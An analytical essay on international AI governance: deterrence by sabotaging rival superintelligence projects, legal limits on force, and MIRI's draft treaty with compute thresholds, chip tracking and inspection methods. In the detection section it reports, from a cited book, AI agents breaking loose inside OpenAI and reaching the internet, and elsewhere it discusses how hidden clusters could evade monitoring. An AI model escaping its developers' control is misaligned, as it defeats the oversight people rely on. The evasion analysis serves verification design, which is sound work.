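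### The ladder and the measures meant to steady it

The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A worried state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this kind of deterrence would be dangerous if left unplanned, so they propose ways to make it more stable. Governments would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and avoid heavily fortifying them, because a rival might take that as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also develop inspections, perhaps done partly by AI, to distinguish a dangerous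 project from a data centre that runs chatbots.

The argument needs five premises:

1. Rivals can see the project.
2. They can tell when it becomes dangerous.
3. They can stop it.
4. They will accept the cost of stopping it.
5. Stopping it will not set off a wider war.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. The threat might still deter a cautious government, which would want to avoid even a moderate risk of losing an expensive project. But if the last premise fails, unlike the others, the result is a war.

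### Can rivals see the project?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with Katzke and Futerman that frontier AI is hard to hide. They add that its data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that most labs have lax security.

Jason Ross Arnold replies in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold points out that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress if much of it comes from better algorithms. When DeepSeek released its cheaply developed R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Washington might also make the opposite mistake if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that China was racing to superintelligence.

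Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread training over many sites or conceal it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that states can see rivals' projects well enough for MAIM to work. Under MAIM, governments would also act violently on what their spies think they have seen, so errors matter more.

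### Can they tell when it becomes dangerous?

The main proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", a fully autonomous form of recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. A state that achieved this first might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous advantage, so its rivals would want to intervene at that point.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that this line comes too late and is too blurred. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Abecassis notes that a model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, and that its makers can improve it considerably after training. A lab can therefore approach the line in steps that each look too small to justify an attack,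 which strategists call salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, so only the response is uncertain. With automated research, governments might also disagree about whether a rival had crossed the line.

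MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but everyone would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. A line that early also looks more like something a treaty would set than a supplement to one.

### Warning time in 2026

Even a clear red line is useless if rivals learn too late that someone has crossed it. Abecassis worries that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that most projections have the process taking months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond.

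Suppose that recursion would take *T* months at the pace of research its rivals had planned for, and that research then speeds up by a factor of *s*. If rivals need *D* months to detect the project and *R* months to decide and respond, the time to spare is

*T*/*s* − *D* − *R*.

With *T* = 12, *D* = 3 and *R* = 2, they have seven months to spare at the expected pace. If research goes twice as fast, they have one month. If it goes four times as fast, they are two months too late. Faster research shrinks the margin because spies and cabinets do not automatically speed up with it, although AI may help them.

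The evidence from 2026 suggests that the margin has shrunk but doesn't show by how much. Nobody can calculate from the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss how many months remain before superintelligence, and Britain's AI Security Institute was unsure how much AI would speed up AI development.

The red line is also now closer to what AI companies ordinarily do. Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait on the assumption that each new frontier model will help to improve later ones. A rival looking for the first use of AI in AI research would therefore already have found it, and would have to judge how much of the research humans still do.

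Detection may also be slow. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, but OpenAI did not disclose the problem until the end of July. More came out in August. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner than the public, but a delay of two months or more would use up most of the warning time in a fast recursion.

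In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive at a single moment that governments can watch for. He expects it to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, since discoveries still need testing and products still need factories. If he is right, governments have more time but less reason to attack. MAIM is most useful in a fast transition, which is also when it would be hardest to operate.

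### Can they stop it?

Physical damage to a large data centre would set a project back, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MIRI accepts that sabotage would delay a project but doubts that it would make the project fail. Developers keep copies of their models and can use other sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. He notes that these exercises are a small sample.

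Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a more basic objection. A state that halts its project loses it, and a state whose project is sabotaged loses it too, so the threat gives little reason to halt. Let *s* now be the chance that rivals find and destroy the project, *V* the value of success, and *c* any cost of the attack beyond the project itself. Compared with giving up and getting nothing, racing is a bad bet only if

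*sc* > (1 − *s*)*V*.

If sabotage works 90% of the time, *c* has to exceed a ninth of *V*, and if it works half the time, *c* has to exceed all of *V*. When *V* is the value of dominating every rival, only a terrible punishment is large enough. MIRI therefore expects that under MAIM, states will gradually move from threatening the project to threatening the country, which is much more dangerous.

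The calculation understates the case for MAIM in one respect, because a state that stops may get something in return. If its rivals stop too, it no longer has to fear being overtaken, whereas a state that has just been sabotaged gets no such assurance. Hendrycks and Khoja also say the threat is useful against a state determined to race, which would have to spend money protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They want MAIM to give states some years to set up something more verifiable, so delay would count as a success.

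### Would anyone do it, and what would happen next?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be confident enough about superintelligence to accept missile strikes on data centres as a response to AI training, which is now normal business. They also note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of retaliation for sabotage.

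Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt to MAIM, as they did to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The bombing of Iran shows that states will sometimes attack a technology before it becomes a weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the bombing left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium.

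Some strategists seem to be taking the idea seriously. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, considers what a country that is behind in developing AGI might do. Stokes thinks cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026). He calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (quoted in Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*), but he still wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need for a strike.

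In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai outlet Kankan News presented the report as proof of America's "black hand". One think tank's paper is not American policy, but Chinese readers might reasonably wonder how different the two are. Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks in these terms yet.

The danger of a wider war comes largely from the pressure to act early. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Suppose a government expects a strike to work and thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as the war the strike might start. It would attack whenever it put the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 10%. Near that threshold, about nine attacks in ten would hit a project that was not about to succeed. Arnold adds that each side would know the other was reasoning this way, and might strike first to avoid being struck.

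*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why the nuclear standoff was calmer. A first strike pays only if its prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize has to exceed 102 if *π* is 0.5, and 910 if *π* is 0.1. Submarines that survive a first strike keep *π* low, so both sides can afford to wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the loser has no second strike, and waiting is itself dangerous.

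Hendrycks and Khoja reject criticism of this kind because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than retaliating afterwards, and does not require the victim to know who sabotaged it. This answers the charge that MAIM is a bad copy of nuclear deterrence, but not the worry about haste, since stopping projects in advance rewards moving early. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better computer security could make things worse, because if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

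Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that states afraid of a rival's superintelligence might attack even without a policy of deterrence, and that declared thresholds would at least make the attacks less surprising. How much this helps depends on whether the thresholds are clear enough to be believed, which is also the problem with the second premise.

### The law on force and intervention

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. *Internet Attacks*, an early analysis of how these rules apply to computer networks, sets out the two exceptions, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. Force must also be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use it merely to punish.

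A missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. A cyberattack that wrecks the machines inside probably is too. One that only slows a training run may not be, but it could still break the rule of non-intervention. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that states may not coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself. Without a treaty, a country's choice of which AI models to train is presumably one of those matters. International law has no general ban on spying, so spying, the lowest step of the ladder, is the easiest to defend.

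Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Current law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and months of warning make it hard to call an attack imminent. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The Council could authorise force against an AI project, but either the United States or China could veto the authorisation.

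The threat of sabotage could also make a resulting treaty invalid. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through an illegal threat of force. A government that accepted inspections because a rival had threatened to bomb its data centres might later argue that the treaty had never bound it. That would be harder to argue if both states had negotiated because they feared a race.

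*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its members accept "Protective Actions" in advance, with force as a last resort. Their consent would strengthen the legal case for such actions between members, but it would not justify attacking a country that had never joined.

### Inspectors, labs and targets

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will lead to inspection by giving states leverage to demand it. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspection a state cannot tell whether a rival has crossed a red line, and so cannot credibly threaten to punish it for doing so. The state would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to AI, and information obtained that way would be hard to trust.

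Fear of a mistaken attack would give a restrained state a reason to admit inspectors without being forced to. In the payoff table, joint restraint is worth 3 to each state. If a restrained state has a 10% chance of suffering a mistaken attack that lowers its payoff by 20, its expected payoff falls to 1, the same as in an open race. Inspections that cut the chance to 2% would raise the expected payoff to 2.6. But inspectors would also learn which buildings mattered most, and a government that expected its rival to attack might keep them out for that reason.

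The threat of sabotage is mostly bad for company safety protocols. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A government would guard these sites closely. It might insist on vetting outside evaluators, like the six people Apollo has inside OpenAI, and would probably refuse foreign ones. Labs would hesitate to publish capability scores or report an escaped agent if the news might prompt Beijing or Washington to attack. Arnold expects states to hide their progress and even spread false information about it.

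The labs could also give governments a much clearer red line than "recursion" by agreeing on a capability limit and letting independent evaluators measure it. They would have to continue publishing results that their own governments might want to keep secret.

Some strategists would rather give up the threat of sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while gathering better intelligence and avoiding a large gap in capability. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reassure its rivals by not building systems that would let it easily overpower them, which might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, emphasise withstanding attacks and do not try to slow AI progress.

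Resilience to sabotage would probably make a strike less tempting, since a strike would achieve less. However, Mazarr's ways of building resilience include hiding and dispersing parts of a country's AI industry, which would make the country much harder for a treaty's inspectors to check. Defending data centres without hiding them would be a better compromise.

### Giving several states a switch

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence tries to make AI development more visible by concentrating most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities, where a new international organisation would hold it and coordinate development. The organisation could cut off a dangerous project, and member states could do the same through shared off-switches or, in an extreme case, by intervening alone. Under the proposal, France, Britain and other willing countries would start a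 coalition, declare their thresholds early and press the leading powers to join.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MAIM** | Any state that fears sabotage | Rival intelligence services, perhaps later inspectors | Sabotage, up to military attack | Visible, vulnerable data centres |
| **Restraint and resilience** | States that promise not to attack | Intelligence services | Retaliation for an attack; no penalty for racing | Secure defences and mutual reassurance |
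| **Multi-sovereign deterrence** | States that pool their chips | The organisation and each member | Loss of computing power, or intervention | A treaty that the leading states accept |

This design combines the two senses of "checks and balances". Voting rules inside the organisation would restrain its managers, and the members' separate power to halt its work would protect them if those rules failed. An off-switch is also far safer than a missile because people can turn the computers back on after a mistake.

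Mistakes would be more common, though. If each state had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, two states would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one needless shutdown, and five would have about a 23% chance. Requiring two states to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also let a violator avoid a shutdown by keeping one or two allies.

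Getting the chips into the facilities is the harder problem. The United States would have to give up control of its largest advantage in AI, and China would have to trust an organisation whose founders were mostly American allies. European threats to intervene are unlikely to persuade either country. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but they would be threatening a nuclear-armed ally or rival over chips it had not agreed to share.

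## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

If governments rely on threats of sabotage, each decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. A treaty could set the limits in advance and provide for inspections. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI until they knew how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and his colleagues think could take decades. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets the same limits on training but shares power among more countries.

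### The limits on training

Both texts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do, so the drafts instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and inspectors can refuse or pause the run |
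| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, except for approved uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for training compute and a hundredth of California's, but those laws only impose safety duties. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about three times the permitted amount, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not improve them much.

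Other proposals would allow larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI limit. The MIRI team calls its numbers guesses. It set them low because setting them too high could be catastrophic, and because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

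### Sixteen chips

A limit on operations achieves little if people can carry them out unobserved, so both drafts require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect a well-funded university lab but hardly any private individuals. Smaller groups of chips can stay where they are, as long as nobody links them into a bigger cluster.

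An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, the time a run takes, in seconds, is

total operations / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4).

Sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴. The MIRI team estimates two years, using assumptions more favourable to a cheat, with faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On either estimate, training a forbidden model from scratch on a small unmonitored cluster would take years.

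The same 16 chips could break the rule on existing models much faster, reaching its limit of 10²³ operations in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in ten weeks on the MIRI team's. Someone could download a strong open-weight model, train it further on a cluster too small for routine monitoring, and pass the legal limit within a year unless a tip-off led inspectors to the site.

### What better algorithms do to the limits

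The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that better algorithms divide the number of operations needed for a given capability by three each year. After *n* years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take 10²⁴ / 3ⁿ.

| Years of progress | Operations for the same capability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
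| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

After five years, the run would be too small even to require reporting. Restoring the original five-year wait after only three years of progress would require cutting the chip limit from 16 to less than one, so inspectors would have to monitor individual chips.

The threefold figure may be too high for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements help mainly at large scale. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for large training runs, or 2.3-fold a year, but perhaps only 20-fold for very small ones. At 2.3-fold a year, the limit would still weaken, but more slowly, and the wait after three years would be about five months instead of ten weeks.

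Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate the MIRI team cites. Another jump of that size could make the thresholds obsolete before anyone revised them. AI systems that do AI research might make such jumps more frequent.

### Restrictions on research

The drafts restrict research as well as computing power, because a cap on computing power alone would let algorithms keep improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, and algorithms account for about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

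The MIRI draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers better AI chips, new ways of making them, and methods for spreading training over many sites, which would help people evade inspection. An international body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody in a member country could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The book's draft also restricts research into any kind of AI other than machine learning.

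### Who would be in charge

In the MIRI draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus and could admit other members later. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and updates the thresholds. Its head can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval at the site before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations begins.

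The book's draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency. Every member has a vote in its annual conference. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. The council decides most matters by majority.

The choice between consensus and majority matters most for challenge inspections, in which inspectors get into a suspected site within 24 hours. Under the MIRI draft, the Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the book's draft, a majority could overrule them, but it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to that.

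A veto would at least look incriminating. The MIRI draft allows any member with credible evidence to act on its own, starting with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, using sabotage or military strikes. The Council reviews the use of force only afterwards, again by consensus. The treaty would raise the chance of detection, but *pL* would exceed 1 between the two largest powers only if each believed the other would punish a violation.

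### Countries that stay out or leave

Members could trade AI chips with one another under supervision. Non-members would normally get no AI chips and no equipment for making them. They would need permission to buy even ordinary advanced chips, including those in phones. If that did not work, members could also stop renting computing power to non-members. These restrictions would give countries a strong reason to join, though a government outside the treaty might reasonably call them coercion.

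Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC produces around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member state. The MIRI team points out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster above the limit, along with its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

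A government that left in order to race would be unlikely to cooperate with any of this. If it expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, enough to count as a frontier model under California's law, in about 29 days. The MIRI team accepts that letting chips exist makes breakout faster, but wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI. It mentions stronger safeguards that it left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

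### Finding the chips

Verification starts with a register, in which each member would list its clusters within 120 days, with locations and serial numbers. Members would also give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Registering new chips looks feasible now because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

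Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the records less accurate. The MIRI team thinks smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

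Satellites can find some of what the registers miss, and they can be used without anyone's permission. How well they work depends on the size of the site.

| H100-class chips | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Unusually large cooling equipment |
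| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | Cooling units like a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9–10 months | A 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites with about 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. That figure comes from a single study, in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

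Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a hostile government could withhold the records, so inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites.

These methods can catch a frontier-sized training run today, but may not be able to for long. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same cluster could match that run's result in three and a half months.

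Inspectors can already visit sites and count chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as labour-intensive and notes that occasional visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares them with lighter checks, such as video tours, which are less intrusive but weaker. An untested idea is to ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back particular chips, which a buyer who had secretly resold them could not do. Governments could try these checks on exported chips before any treaty exists.

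### Checking what the chips are doing

After inspectors find a data centre, they must still verify that it is being used to answer customers' questions and not to train a forbidden model. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than ordinary use does. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore prevent training while still allowing ordinary use, at least with the algorithms of 2025.

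*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three more precise methods. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity. Devices on the network could record the data passing between chips. Or power meters could measure how heavily a cluster is being used, while inspectors rerun samples of the work its owner has declared. If the declared jobs account for only 90% of the computing power implied by the meter readings, the owner has to explain the other 10%.

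None of the three is ready to use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until engineers have solved many problems, including how to build devices that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that problem by describing a way to record the traffic into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust.

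The MIRI team expects secure on-chip monitoring to take two to five years to develop. Until then, its draft would require inspectors at data centres and the shutdown of any chips they could not verify. That would work today, but it would be expensive and unpopular if it meant switching off services that millions of people use.

The inspectors' job has also become harder since the MIRI team wrote its draft. In 2025 the team thought that running existing models would do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors mainly had to look for training. Anthropic now assumes that each new frontier model will help improve later ones. Inspectors would therefore also have to distinguish models serving customers from models doing AI research, and slow cables would not reveal the difference. The conference version of July 2026 still describes the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today",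 which looks optimistic.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues find that methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Intelligence agencies already watch rival AI projects. The MIRI draft would forbid members from interfering with one another's satellites and would give the United States and China everything the technical body learned.

Whistleblowers could report violations that satellites miss. The draft would void any contract term, such as a non-disclosure clause, that stopped them from doing so. It would also protect them from dismissal and offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying them as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

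If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18% for a project with 20 people. The real chances might be much lower, because a government would also choose loyal staff and threaten them. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of both whistleblowing and interviews unclear for similar reasons.

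Small teams matter most for the research ban. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers worked out about half of them on fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. Some of these ideas would fail at larger scale, and testing them there would take more chips and make the work easier to detect. But inspectors cannot count on finding early research by looking for hardware.

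Governments could monitor the researchers instead. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Scher lists 28 ways to check on them and their employers, including resident auditors, AI programs that search a company's code for banned methods, and sting operations. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people obey the law. Monitoring would be harder if AI systems took over the research, because there would be fewer people to interview or to report violations, and copies of a model are much easier to hide than scientists.

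### Turning the treaty into duties on labs

Each member would have to pass or amend laws to bind its companies, and the MIRI draft also requires each to put a national agency in charge of the research ban. A US statute would have to ban the largest training runs, admit foreign inspectors, require owners to register their clusters, and set penalties. OpenAI, for example, would have to stop its frontier training and show Chinese inspectors the code for its smaller runs.

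Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. That means 67 votes if all 100 attend, which in practice requires support from both parties. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999.

Ratification alone would probably not bind a lab. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaty promises have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, almost six years after the United States signed it. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training limit negotiated at the start of such a delay would be more than 500 times too high by the end.

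There are faster routes, but each is weaker in some way:

- **An agreement approved by Congress.** Ordinary majorities in both houses can authorise one, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold. Congress approved the SALT I limits on missile launchers in this way.
- **An agreement by the president alone.** This is quick, but it cannot override existing statutes or create new crimes, and the next president could abandon it. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether that includes AI training is debatable.
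- **A political commitment.** The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form on the American side, and President Trump left it in 2018.
- **Parallel laws.** Congress and China could each cap training at home, with a clause suspending the cap if the other side stopped enforcing its own. No treaty would be necessary, but neither country would have a right to inspect the other.

An agreement approved by Congress seems the most promising of these, because one act could both approve it and impose the duties on labs.

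When the technical body tightened a threshold, American labs might not have to obey, because a federal appeals court held in 2006 that decisions taken by the members of an ozone treaty after ratification were not enforceable American law. The statute would therefore need to let an agency adopt new thresholds quickly. It would also have to provide for warrants when a company refused to admit inspectors. The chemical weapons law does this, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China would be unlikely to accept that exception for American data centres.

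The research ban might conflict with freedom of speech. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb might have tested whether this rule is constitutional, but the government dropped the case.

China's ratification would be simpler. The Standing Committee of its legislature ratifies important treaties, and the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts. The leadership could easily impose the limits on Chinese labs or exempt a secret project from them, so American negotiators would care much more about inspection than about the text of Chinese law.

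| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI draft** | Member states | The technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors and spies | Sanctions, loss of chips, or force as a last resort | Great-power balance, since the two leading members hold vetoes |
| **Book's draft** | Member states | An international agency | The same, after a majority vote or by individual members | Great powers accepting that others can outvote them |
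| **National statute** | Labs and chip owners | A national agency, with foreign inspectors | Fines, prison or closure | The treaty, to reassure it that foreign labs face the same limits |

### Objections

The MIRI team concedes that a halt would forgo useful AI, cost investors money and give up America's lead. It replies that people would keep today's models and specialised tools, and that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. A halt is worth these losses to someone who accepts that figure and thinks it would remove most of the risk, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would worry more about medicines arriving decades late. The team does not try to settle which estimate is right, and gives only a short argument that AI is hard to align with human interests.

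Some critics would prefer a short pause, during which AI systems could do the safety research. The MIRI team answers that early AGI may not be skilled enough or trustworthy enough to do it. That is a good reason not to fix the length of the pause in advance, but it does not show that the pause must last decades.

The team agrees that bans on research are "normally a bad idea" but sees no alternative, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. It cites as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to attempt certain genetic experiments. But the biologists chose those limits themselves. Under the treaty, officials would question AI researchers about their work and track their employment, and the body that policed the ban could also redefine what was banned. An independent court of appeal would help, but neither draft includes one.

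A treaty that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks scientists could also help an authoritarian government. The MIRI team replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This is a strong argument against continuing the race, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. India or France, for instance, would have to accept limits that only the United States and China could change. The book's draft treats such countries more fairly, but this makes the United States and China less likely to join.

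The most immediate objection is that no major government wants such a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts this but argues that political will can appear suddenly, after a near miss or a surge of public concern. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. A president who doubts that anyone could catch China cheating, for example, has little reason to take political risks for a treaty.

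MIRI suggests building up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips on its own territory. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come only after they had tested the verification methods together.

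The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second of these stages, but the two governments have skipped most of the first. They have announced no promise about cyberattacks and no national registers of chips. Each could start a register without the other's consent, and it would help enforce domestic law even without the treaty.

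## A joint AGI project modelled on Intelsat

MIRI's draft treaty would stop its members from building more capable AI. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that a group of democracies build AGI together and ban frontier training outside their project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan and a plain-English draft of the treaty. He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

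MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from the project's monopoly on AGI development and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The project would have a monopoly either because treaties banned rivals or because no rival could keep up. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts, a stricter definition than many.

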